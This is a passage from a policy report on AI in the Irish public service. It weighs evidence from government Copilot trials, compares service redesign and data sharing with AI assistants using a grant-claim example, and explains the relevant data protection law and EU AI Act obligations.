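The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. However, testing productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the analysts collected little data on it, so they may have missed an increase.

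A later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey answers from 1,716 licence holders with those from a proper comparison group of 2,535 staff without licences. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and included only central office staff, so the results don't cover people who work in jobcentres. The department gave out licences first come, first served, often with a nomination from a manager or colleague.

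The headline result was a saving of 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. The unadjusted difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and adjusting for grade, age, job and health barely changed it. It rose to 19 when the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI. They argued that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving in a simple comparison. This is plausible, but they measured interest after staff had started using Copilot. If using Copilot made people keener, the adjustment could distort the result.

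It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The analysts estimated daily savings on eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The average of the eight is 19, so the headline figure looks like an average per task. The eight savings add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a seven-hour day, which is hard to believe. Staff may be bad at estimating how they spend their time. The evaluation is fairly good evidence that Copilot users spent less time on routine work than similar colleagues, but its estimate of the time saved is unreliable.

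Programmers reported larger savings. More than 1,000 technical staff across 50 departments tried AI coding assistants, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reported that participants estimated they saved 56 minutes a day, but the evaluators warned that they might have overestimated out of optimism. Few public servants write software, so this result is a poor guide to the savings from drafting letters.

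### The Australian trials

Australia tested Copilot in the first half of 2024. It offered the tool to more than 7,600 staff, and the trial cost over A$1.2 million, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*, staff estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a day when summarising information and about the same when writing first drafts.

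The agency, which coordinated the trial, said these figures were probably an upper bound because they assumed people did the tasks every day. iTnews reported in *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* that two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less. Someone who saves an hour on each of two days a week saves an average of 24 minutes per working day, so the Australian and British estimates may be closer than they look.

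Australian managers disagreed about Copilot's effects. Across government, about 65 per cent of those surveyed thought it had improved the quality and efficiency of their teams' work. But in the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), which covered 218 staff over 14 weeks, 59 per cent of managers saw no effect on efficiency and 80 per cent saw none on timeliness, though only 49 managers answered. Managers may not be good judges of these effects, since the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* record that 61 per cent could not confidently identify work produced with Copilot.

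Treasury staff were also less impressed than they had expected to be. Before the trial, 85 per cent thought Copilot would help them complete tasks faster, and afterwards 49 per cent agreed that it had. Some individual uses were very successful. One official used it to compare suppliers' quotes against a list of criteria in under an hour, including checks, instead of the usual six or seven, though officials who rarely buy anything would not get that benefit.

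### What is left of 26 minutes

Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a seven-hour working day. That would be a respectable gain for office software, but some of it may be lost.

Some of the time saved goes on checking. The Digital Transformation Agency found that drafts almost always needed editing and that some staff read whole documents to look for errors. Up to 7 per cent of respondents said that Copilot had added time to a given task. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies AI and data, reported in Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* that staff differed significantly in how long they spent checking AI transcripts. It is unclear how much checking time the British respondents had already subtracted. If someone forgot to count ten minutes of checking a day, the saving would fall to 16 minutes, or just under 4 per cent.

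Staff surveys also miss the extra work these tools can create for other people. If Copilot makes it easy to turn three bullet points into two pages, the writer saves time but every reader has more to read. None of the trials seems to have measured this.

The licence fee is a smaller problem. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would cover it by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. The British estimate implies a saving of 130 minutes a week, ten times as much, so the fee would be worth paying even if staff had exaggerated their savings several times over. The calculation would come out somewhat differently at Irish prices and salaries, and it leaves out training, technical support and organising files. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found many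 estimates of value for money did not properly account for lifetime costs, or for what else the money could have bought.

The biggest uncertainty is how the saved time will be used. Sixteen people who each save 26 minutes together save about one person's working day, but that time is spread across all sixteen, a few minutes at a time. To turn it into more output, a manager has to know it exists and use it, such as by giving each caseworker an extra file. Otherwise staff will decide for themselves how to use it.

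Officials often seem to use the time they save sensibly. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 per cent of those asked said they had used it for other work, and around 60 per cent said they had used it to plan or to improve the quality of their work. In Australia, about 40 per cent of participants said they had been able to move time to more valuable activities. Some officials at the Department for Business and Trade took training or went for a walk at lunchtime, which may benefit them but does not increase the number of decisions made. The Government Digital Service said it could not identify how its participants had spent the time.

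Multiplying 6 per cent by Ireland's 50,000 civil servants would therefore not show that AI had freed up 3,000 people's worth of work. Applicants would not necessarily get an answer sooner either.

### Newer models and AI agents

All these trials tested assistants from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The poor results on slides and spreadsheets are probably out of date, and so are many of the complaints about invented facts. The same trials run today would very likely find larger savings on individual tasks.

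A randomised experiment with a slightly newer model gives a more encouraging picture of quality. For *AI and the future of work*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave 500 people recruited online one of four work tasks each and let a random half use a model released in early 2025. Those with AI scored 25 per cent higher on average, and 61 per cent higher per minute. Together, these figures imply that they took roughly a fifth less time, but the difference in time was not statistically significant in an experiment of this size.

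The effects differed by task. People interpreting information for others finished 42 per cent sooner with AI, with no gain in quality. On two other tasks, AI improved the quality of the work by over 20 per cent but saved no time, and on a planning task it made no clear difference. The participants were not civil servants working on real files, but the results suggest that a survey covering only time saved could miss much of the benefit.

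Other findings from the older trials depend less on the model. Even with a better assistant, managers will have to decide how to use the time it frees. Officials will still have to check drafts for as long as they are responsible for them, although they should find fewer mistakes. They may check less carefully as mistakes become rarer.

Some Irish departments may also be using a weaker product than the one in the trials, such as Copilot Chat or a free version of Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions explained that the free version can hold a conversation and write text but does not connect to the organisation's own data. Staff who use it would probably save less time finding information, the task with the largest estimated saving in that department's trial.

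The trials are least useful for judging AI agents. Microsoft added what it called agents to Copilot partway through the British trial, but the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. They were tailored assistants connected to a department's documents and could not work through a grant application by themselves. The AI Security Institute planned to test agents on its tasks with minimal human help.

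An agent also needs a different kind of evaluation. An assistant can be judged by how much faster the official works. For an agent that handles most of a file, it makes more sense to count the files it completes correctly, the files it passes to staff and the time staff spend repairing the rest. An agent could save far more than 26 minutes a day, or it could leave staff with a backlog of files that take longer to fix than they would have taken to process. The Copilot surveys can't show which is more likely.

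### Whether the tools are worth having anyway

There is a good case for buying assistants without waiting for proof of higher output, because the break-even point is low and staff value them. In the cross-government trial, 82 per cent said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than similar colleagues, although people who are happy at work may be more likely to volunteer for a trial.

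The benefits for some disabled staff are more persuasive. An official with a hearing disability at the Department for Business and Trade said they could relax in meetings because Copilot kept a record. Neurodivergent staff there were more likely than others to recommend it. The Australian Treasury also reported benefits for part-time staff, who could read summaries of meetings they had missed. An employer might reasonably pay for these benefits even if the tool did not increase output.

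Critics could accept all of this and still object to a general rollout. If some staff benefit greatly, that is a reason to give licences to those staff, and the Australian Treasury recommended giving priority to people who could show a likely benefit or who faced barriers at work. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to public value. According to Markson, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants evaluators to track error rates, service quality and fairness of access as well as time. The institute warned that a single productivity estimate can influence decisions to spend billions.

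The critics are right about the evidence, but their argument doesn't justify keeping the tools from people who would use them. For a regular user, the likely saving is well above the cost of the licence. The evidence is much too thin to support the promise of shorter waiting times that officials reportedly made to ministers.

If the Department is going to introduce assistants gradually anyway, it could collect better evidence of their savings fairly cheaply. It could choose at random which offices get them first, then compare the number of cases each office completes, the errors it makes and how long people wait. This would work best where many offices handle similar applications. It would be much harder in a policy unit, where people often disagree about what counts as good output.

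## How redesigning a service differs from adding a tool

An AI assistant can help an official write a letter in half the time, but the applicant still fills in the same form and the official still has to wait for the same documents. Service redesign, much of which needs no AI, changes the steps, data and decisions that make up a public service, and sometimes makes the letter unnecessary.

To understand the call to rethink how government operates, it helps to follow a single claim through an office and ask what an assistant, an agent or plain data sharing between public bodies would change at each step.

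### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a county council gives means-tested grants to adapt disabled people's homes. Irish councils run schemes like this, though the example simplifies the rules. A woman applies on behalf of her father, who has been unable to climb into his bath since his stroke.

Before she can apply, she has to learn that the grant exists and work out whether her father qualifies. A chatbot on the council's website could answer her questions at midnight, and an agent could fill in most of the form. Data sharing might help more, because the form could be much shorter if the council could see the name, address and date of birth that her father has already given another public body. The worst failure would be a chatbot wrongly telling her that her father doesn't qualify, because she would never apply and the council would never learn of the mistake.

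The council then needs evidence of the father's income, his ownership of the house and his medical condition. Much of the avoidable delay probably arises here, because one missing page can hold up a file for weeks. An assistant could draft the letter asking for the page. An agent could detect the gap within minutes and ask for the page while she still had the papers at hand. With shared records, the council would get the income figure and the property record directly. But records go out of date. If he stopped working in March, last year's income could make him look too well off, so the council should show him the figures and let him correct them before it decides.

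An official next checks the file against the rules. An assistant could summarise a long report from an occupational therapist, and an agent could separate the complete, consistent files from those with conflicts. With shared records, officials would also have fewer documents to inspect for forgery. However, the summary might omit the one sentence that mattered, or the system might match the father with somebody else's record, because many men in Ireland share a name such as John Murphy.

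Some decisions are mostly arithmetic, such as whether income is below a threshold. Ordinary software can apply a rule like that, and it is easier to check than a language model because the same inputs always give the same answer. Other decisions need judgement, such as whether someone needs a level shower or a whole new bathroom downstairs. An assistant could set out the considerations and an agent could recommend an answer, within the legal limits on automated decisions. But officials who approve fifty recommendations an hour are barely using their own judgement. A mistake in the software also affects every similar claim until someone notices, not just the files one careless official handles.

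The council then has to tell the family what it decided and why. An assistant is well suited to writing a clear letter, and an agent could send it at once and book the engineer's visit. With data sharing, the council could tell other bodies about the decision, so the family wouldn't have to prove the same facts again for related help. The danger is that the letter could be fluent but give the wrong reason. If the real problem was a missing medical report and the letter gives the father's income as the reason, his daughter will appeal on the wrong point.

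An assistant could help her write her appeal and help the appeals officer put the file in order. An agent might detect that the refusal relied on an old income figure and return the claim for correction without a hearing. This requires the council to keep a record of exactly which data it used when it made the decision. If the appeals officer relies on the same faulty summary as the first official, the mistake will probably go uncorrected. AI also makes appeals easier to write, so there may be more of them.

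In this example, assistants mainly speed up work that officials already do, and agents reduce the time a file waits between steps. Shared records can remove the work entirely, but only where another public body already holds a reliable answer.

### How often chatbots get the rules wrong

Researchers can fairly easily measure wrong answers at the application step by asking a chatbot the questions that the public asks and checking its answers. The US midterm elections in November 2026 prompted a large test of this kind. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

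The figures come from a nonprofit that commissioned tests of seven AI products. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google searches (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained a factual error or outdated information. More importantly, 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

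Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's voting answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a worse overall result in September, with nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Nix's figure is higher partly because it includes incomplete answers, so comparing the two doesn't show whether chatbots improved in between.

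A chatbot that answers only from a council's own current pages should do better than these general products, probably by a wide margin. But grant rules, like voting rules, differ from place to place and change on fixed dates, and old versions stay on the web. If 5.9 per cent of its answers could mislead someone, a public service chatbot that answered 100,000 questions a year would give 5,900 such answers. Telephone helpline staff also make mistakes, so a fair test would put the same questions to them.

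Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, against 14 per cent of the same questions in English. An Irish public body would need to test its chatbot separately in Irish, and in the languages of recent immigrants if it intended them to use it. Linking each answer to the official page that supports it and offering a way to reach a person would also be sensible.

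### What happens to the queue

The paper reportedly promises shorter waits, which matter because correct answers don't help much if claims then wait for months. A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether a change speeds up the work or removes some of it. The numbers are invented, except for the 6 per cent, which comes from the British estimate of time saved.

Suppose 12,000 claims are waiting. Each week 1,000 new ones arrive and staff decide 1,000, so the backlog stays the same. If staff take claims in order, a new one waits 12 weeks.

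| Change | New claims needing staff each week | Staff decisions each week | Weekly fall in backlog | Weeks to clear backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Never clears |
| Assistants help staff decide 6 per cent more | 1,000 | 1,060 | 60 | 200 |
| Shared records settle 30 per cent of new claims on arrival | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 40 |
| Both | 700 | 1,060 | 360 | About 33 |

The assistant would increase decisions by 6 per cent only if staff spent all the time they saved on making more decisions, and the trials did not show that they do. Even with that increase, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. Shared records would clear it in 40 weeks because 300 fewer people would join the queue each week.

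The comparison may overstate the advantage of shared records. The 30 per cent figure is a guess. If records could settle only 6 per cent of new claims, the two changes would work equally fast. The calculation also assumes that staff and application numbers stay constant, that automatic answers are right, and that all claims take the same amount of work.

The assumption that all claims take equal work is the least realistic, since software will tend to settle the easy ones. Suppose each easy claim would have taken staff half as long as a harder one. For the first 12 weeks, staff would still decide 1,000 claims a week from the old mixture. After that, only harder claims would be left, and the same staff could decide 850 a week. The backlog would then take about 68 weeks to clear, which is much longer than the 40 weeks under equal work but still about a third of the time it takes with assistants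 alone.

The council could also run the existing backlog through the shared records. If 30 per cent of those 12,000 claims were equally easy to settle, the queue would drop almost immediately to 8,400, which would take 28 weeks to clear under the original assumptions.

Many waits have little to do with how fast anyone decides. An emergency department patient who needs a hospital bed must wait until one is free, however quickly software processes the admission. The father in the example might get his grant in a day and then wait six months for a builder. A shortage of occupational therapists could delay his application before it reached the council. The law also requires some waits, such as periods in which neighbours can object to a planning application. AI may help a little, for instance by predicting when beds will become free, but adding capacity takes money and time.

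### Redesigns abroad

Estonia's family benefits service is one of the best-known redesigned services. Since 2019, most new parents there have not had to start an application. When they register a birth, the Social Insurance Board's system checks state registers, works out which benefits the family can get and makes an offer for the parent to confirm. Estonia did this with linked registers and fixed rules, so AI contributed little or nothing to the result.

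The OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* argues for services like this in general, because support is more likely to reach those who need it, and not only those who are good at dealing with bureaucracy, when a government acts before people ask. But acting early depends on agencies being able to share data in ways that people trust, and on many services using the same digital identity.

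Massachusetts offers a better measure of how much one step can matter. The state used to automatically enrol some low-income people in free health insurance if they qualified but had not picked a plan. Around 2010, it began requiring them to choose one themselves. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, the economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that this extra step reduced enrolment by 33 per cent and disproportionately excluded people who were young, healthy or poor. AI played no part in the difference, because the state already knew who qualified.

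That result concerns how many people got insurance, not how long they waited, and insurance differs from a home grant. But it suggests that removing a step could lengthen the queue by bringing in more applications. If adding a step cuts enrolment by a third, removing it would raise enrolment by about half. If applications in the invented example rose by half, to 1,500 a week, shared records would settle 450 of them and leave 1,050 for staff. The backlog would grow by 50 a week, although the extra applicants might well have simpler claims. More people would get help but some would wait longer, so a minister who judged the redesign by waiting times alone could mistake it for a failure.

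AI matters more where information arrives as ordinary language, as in Revenue's query routing. In the grant example, a model might extract the relevant facts from the therapist's report. It would add little to checking who owns the house, which a database lookup gives exactly.

### What the Strategy plans

The government already has plans for redesigning services. The Department of the Taoiseach's Strategy, *Digital Ireland*, sets two targets for 2030: all key public services should be digital, and people should use 90 per cent of services online. The Irish Government's *Digital Public Services Plan 2030* lists close to 190 key services and sets out a phased schedule for them. That plan dates from November 2025, a year before the paper, and Chambers's Department leads the work.

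Both targets can be read in more than one way. The 90 per cent target applies to "applicable" services, which presumably leaves out some that people cannot sensibly use online. It is also unclear whether the target is for nine in ten transactions to happen online, or for nine in ten services to have most of their users online. A busy service such as motor tax would count for far more under the first reading.

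Existing figures are only a rough guide to how far Ireland has to go. According to Biometric Update's *Use of digital ID to access essential services jumps in Ireland*, 79 per cent of internet users logged in to a public or private online service with an electronic ID in 2025, and 63 per cent completed a tax return digitally. These figures cover only people who are already online, and someone who logs in once a year to pay tax may do everything else by post.

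The bigger weakness is that a service can meet both targets without getting faster. All 12,000 people in the invented queue could apply online and still wait 12 weeks. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Apply* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter, promises that by 2030 every interaction with public services will be "simpler, faster, and more intuitive". But the Strategy's list of deliverables for general public services has no target for waiting times.

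The planned method is more ambitious than the targets. The Strategy wants public bodies to organise services around "life events" such as starting school, becoming a parent or retiring. eolas Magazine reported that Frankie Feighan, a TD for Sligo-Leitrim, said officials had mapped 189 services across 17 of these events. The redesign is due by 2028. A family dealing with a stroke may need help from the council, the health service and the Department of Social Protection, each of which may now ask for much the same information. Under the Strategy's "capture once share many" approach, the family would give it once and public bodies would pass it on.

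Feighan expects less paperwork, faster decisions and more staff time for complex cases, according to eolas Magazine. All three are plausible if public bodies share the data. If they only put a single website in front of separate offices, people will find the forms more easily but the offices will have just as much work.

The Strategy gives AI a supporting role in this. A Government Digital Wallet, an app for official documents, was due by the end of 2026, with AI features planned to fill in forms, recommend services and send reminders. These would help most at the start of a claim. Departments would also get central AI tools and advice from a new advisory unit. The Strategy does not explain how AI would change the way individual claims are checked or decided, and the paper may have been an attempt to fill that gap.

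The Strategy states that nobody will have to go online, and that savings from digital services should pay for better help for people who need it. A department will find this commitment hard to keep if it closes counters before the savings arrive. If a service receives 1,000 claims a week, meeting the 90 per cent target would still leave 100 people applying by post, by phone or in person. They may include many of the oldest and poorest applicants, so officials should compare their waiting times with those of online applicants.

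### Sharing data between public bodies

Irish public bodies need legal permission to pass people's details to one another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies use personal data for their "legitimate interests" in some circumstances, but public bodies cannot rely on this for their official work. Arthur Cox's *New provisions to allow sharing of data by public bodies* explains that most public bodies therefore needed a specific Irish or EU law that allowed them to share data. The Data Sharing and Governance Act 2019 created a more general permission.

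Ireland's *Data Sharing and Governance Act 2019* allows a public body to share personal data for listed purposes where no other law provides for it. One purpose is to spare people from supplying the same information again. Another is to establish whether someone is entitled to a service, based on information they have already given to a public body. The sharing must also be necessary for the bodies' functions and proportionate in its effect on people's rights.

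The bodies first have to write an agreement that specifies the data, the purpose, the security measures and how long they will keep the information. According to the Department of Public Expenditure's *Data Sharing Agreement Register*, the public then has 28 days to comment, the Data Governance Board reviews the agreement, and the bodies adopt the board's recommendations before the agreement goes on the register. They must then review the arrangement at least every five years. Another public body can join an existing agreement later, so thirty-one local authorities would not necessarily have to negotiate separate agreements.

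In the grant example, the Act could probably help the council confirm the father's address, but the council would need a different legal basis for getting evidence of income and medical need, which are the hardest facts for the family to prove. The Act's general sharing rules exclude special categories of personal data, which include health data, so they would not cover his medical report. Apart from an exception for some business information, the Act leaves the confidentiality rules in tax law unchanged, so the council would probably need permission under tax law to get his income from Revenue. The Act also leaves most of the separate rules on sharing social welfare data unchanged.

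Chambers has a stronger power under section 14, which lets the minister direct public bodies to share information. The minister must first consult the bodies and get the consent of any minister responsible for them, and the bodies must then comply. A direction cannot override a law that prohibits the sharing, but it could end a stalemate between two bodies that each want the other to go first.

The Act also lets the minister designate a database as a "base registry", an official source of facts that many bodies use. If the registry is good enough for a body's purpose, that body generally must not collect the same information elsewhere. This comes close to making "capture once" a legal duty. It also makes accuracy more important, because a wrong address in a base registry would affect every body that relies on it.

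The Act dates from March 2019, but its last provisions did not come into force until 16 December 2022, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Data Sharing Agreements and the Data Sharing Agreement Register*. The Department has since tried to make data-sharing agreements easier to set up. The Irish Government's *Minister Chambers announces publication of the Data Sharing Support Suite* describes new templates, a guide to joining existing agreements, and standards for the interfaces through which one computer system requests data from another.

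The 28-day consultation is short compared with the years for which an agreement may run, and publication lets people find out who has their data, though officials who want faster reform may see the consultation and review as red tape. Negotiating the agreement beforehand probably takes much longer, as does changing other laws. Sherlock's *Government Aiming For 'Digital Wallet' Of Life Milestones By 2030* reports that in late 2025 the government asked all departments to review their legislation and give priority to amendments that would support digital services. The Strategy adds a digital readiness check for new laws. If these reviews gave councils a clear right to check an applicant's income, they could improve the grant more than a better chatbot would.

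### Legacy systems

Even with legal permission, the computers may not be able to exchange the data. One of them may be a legacy system, an old system that a public body still depends on and that is hard to change or connect to others. It might update only overnight, or store an address as a single line of text when the newer system expects separate fields. If the council's grant software couldn't receive an income figure, an official would have to look it up and type it in. The family would still avoid filling in a form, but the council would save much less work than with an automatic transfer.

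The Strategy acknowledges the problem only briefly. Its chapter on public services says departments will work together to overcome legacy infrastructure, but it doesn't list the systems or give a budget for replacing them. eolas Magazine's *Becoming a global AI hub* adds that sharing data across departments will require significant organisational and cultural change. For example, two offices may define "household income" differently, and at least one has to change its definition before their systems can exchange that data.

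Britain faces the same problem. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th January 2026* (2026), the UK government said it would begin by getting a full picture of its digital systems, removing legacy technology and providing common platforms. Finding out which systems exist is a sensible first step for Ireland too.

An AI agent could operate an old system through the screen as a clerk does, copying the income figure from one program to another. This shortcut might work within weeks, and it may be the right choice for a system that is due for replacement. But the agent could fail when someone changes the screen, or copy a figure into the wrong file. The council would also still be paying for the old system, and would have to supervise the agent as well.

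AI may be more useful for replacing the software. Coding agents can read old programs, explain what they do, write new versions and test whether both produce the same results on past claims. That should make replacement considerably cheaper than it was a few years ago. People will still have to decide what to do when the old program applies a rule that nobody can find in the legislation but that thousands of existing payments depend on.

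The queue calculation assumed that shared records would work from the first day. If connecting the systems took 160 weeks, just over three years, shared records would clear the backlog no sooner than assistants would. Large government computer projects have often taken longer than that.

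## What the law allows AI to do in public decisions

In broad terms, Irish and EU law lets officials use AI to help with almost any case. Software may also approve claims on its own where legislation authorises it, but automatic refusals are much harder to make lawfully. The EU's special duties for systems that assess eligibility for benefits apply from December 2027, and public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

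### The Guidelines

A department would probably begin with the Guidelines, which run to 84 pages, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*. They are official advice, so ignoring them would not in itself be unlawful, though the law also requires some of the steps. The Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025) reported that the Department designed them as a "living document" that it can revise as technology and regulation change.

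The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) lists chatbots, translation, policy analysis, draft reports and "algorithms for decision-making" as permitted uses. Staff may also use AI to spot anomalies and predict outcomes from past behaviour, according to The Irish Times. Eighteen months after the Department approved these uses, its officials reportedly told ministers that public bodies used AI for little more than drafting and summarising.

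The advice on generative AI is more cautious. RTÉ reported that the Guidelines advise against free public tools such as ChatGPT because they lack "suitable management and oversight" and because suppliers could train their models on whatever staff type in. The NCSC's *Cybersecurity Guidance on Generative AI for PSBs* (public service bodies), quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *GenAI in the public sector*, makes a broader recommendation that public bodies restrict generative AI by default and allow it only with an approved business case. Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, welcomed this default, but it is hard to reconcile with Chambers's aim of broader use.

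A public body should start by considering the option of doing nothing before it buys anything, partly because early adopters of new technology tend to pay more, as Sheehan (2025) explains in *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation*. If it goes ahead, it should consult its data protection officer and complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks its use of personal data creates for people. The GDPR already requires this assessment where those risks are likely to be high. The body also needs a contingency plan it can activate at short notice.

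Public bodies should also look for bias and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or reading something AI produced, according to PRII (2025), Ireland's public relations institute. In June 2026 the government issued further guidelines for public bodies adopting AI. The Law Society Gazette's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* reported that the Minister for Justice, Jim O'Callaghan, stressed security.

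One example in the Guidelines is software that screens applications for basic eligibility. Sheehan reports that someone in the organisation must remain accountable for each component of such a system throughout its life. This is weaker than requiring someone to consider each application, since a manager could be accountable for 10,000 decisions without reading any of them.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

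Data protection law is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing a disabled person a grant would almost certainly have such an effect. The rule covers ordinary software as well as AI, so a public body cannot avoid it by using a simple formula instead of a language model.

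There are three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for a contract, and the second covers decisions made with the person's explicit consent. Neither helps a benefits office much, because a benefit is not normally a contract and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. The third covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided the law also protects people's rights.

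Under section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the third exception applies only if an enactment authorises or requires the decision. If the decision grants the person's request, section 57 requires no further safeguards. Otherwise, the public body must let the person make representations, ask for human intervention and request an appeal.

This difference between approvals and refusals makes sense because a wrongly approved grant costs the state money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to wash at home. With suitable legislation, the council could let software approve the easy claims and pass all the others to officials. It would have to be careful with partial awards, since a family that applied for a downstairs bathroom and is offered a level shower has not been granted what it asked for.

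Information about the father's stroke is health data, and Article 22 generally prohibits automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. Even automatic approval of his grant would therefore need carefully drafted legislation, as well as the permissions for sharing his data.

Article 22 still applies if an official simply clicks "confirm" on every result. EU data protection regulators say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must actually consider the relevant information. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score to decide whether to lend. A benefits office whose staff nearly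 always followed a risk score could face a similar argument.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Essential benefits probably include help with adapting a disabled person's home, but not a grant for a street festival.

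Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from the duties because they do not materially influence decisions. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment by a person. The supplier must document why it considers the system exempt. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, is never exempt.

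The Act calls a body that uses a system its "deployer". A council deploying a high-risk system would have to follow the supplier's instructions and have trained staff oversee the system, with the authority to overrule it. It would have to make sure any data it supplied was relevant, monitor the system for problems, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell applicants that AI was helping to make decisions about them. If a decision seriously affected someone, they could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

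Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use almost any system on the high-risk list. The main exception is systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. The assessment must set out who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body then notifies the regulator of the results.

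Much of this overlaps with the data protection assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets a public body copy the relevant parts of that assessment into its rights assessment or cross-refer to them. The European Commission's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply to systems like these from 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

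| Date | What applies to public bodies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that assess eligibility for benefits, including rights assessments |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 |

The 2030 deadline gives departments an incentive to start using systems before 2 December 2027. If a department started using a benefits system the day before, it could have until August 2030 to comply, as long as nobody significantly changed the design. A system introduced on 2 December would have to comply immediately. The extra 32 months might tempt ministers who want quick results, but Article 22 and the rest of data protection law apply throughout.

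Departments could also take on heavier legal duties by accident. If officials buy a general AI assistant for drafting and then set it up to assess who qualifies for a grant, the department may legally become the system's "provider", responsible for the technical and testing duties that normally fall on the supplier. The original supplier usually has to help, but under the European Union amendments it does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Departments should check the contract for this restriction before using a product for a new purpose.

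### Ireland's 2026 Act and the AI Office

The AI Act applies directly in Ireland, but each country has to provide its own regulators and penalties. Ireland did so in the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 21 July. The Irish Act adds no duties for the organisations it regulates, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The department also promised further legislation in the autumn, partly to deal with the Omnibus.

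The 2026 Act created the AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, previously an executive director at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The office coordinates other regulators, helps them find technical expertise, raises public awareness and promotes AI innovation. It does not approve each department's AI system in advance.

Existing regulators are responsible for most enforcement, each in its own field. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) lists fifteen authorities that the government had named by September 2025. They include the Data Protection Commission, the Central Bank and the Health Service Executive, which runs public hospitals and is likely to be a major user of AI itself. Nine bodies that protect people's rights, including the Ombudsman, also have special powers to obtain information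 about AI systems.

The AI Office is independent, although the Minister for Enterprise can direct it in writing to comply with government AI policy. Lynch and Davis explain that this power doesn't cover fines or the office's work coordinating regulators, and that the minister must lay each direction before the Oireachtas. These limits seem a reasonable protection, but the office may still find it awkward to promote AI for a government whose departments it helps to regulate.

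Regulators can seek fines of up to €1 million against public bodies. Companies can face fines of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the high-risk duties. An independent adjudicator decides whether there has been a breach and sets the fine, which takes effect only when the High Court confirms it.

A fine is a fairly weak threat to a department because the money goes back to the Exchequer, the state's central fund. Bad publicity might matter more, but under the Oireachtas text a regulator "may" publish a finding and is not required to. Until the regulator publishes, the body concerned commits an offence if it discloses the notice without permission. Regulators can also prohibit the use of a system, which would probably worry a department more than a fine if thousands of payments depended on that system.

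### Reasons and discretion

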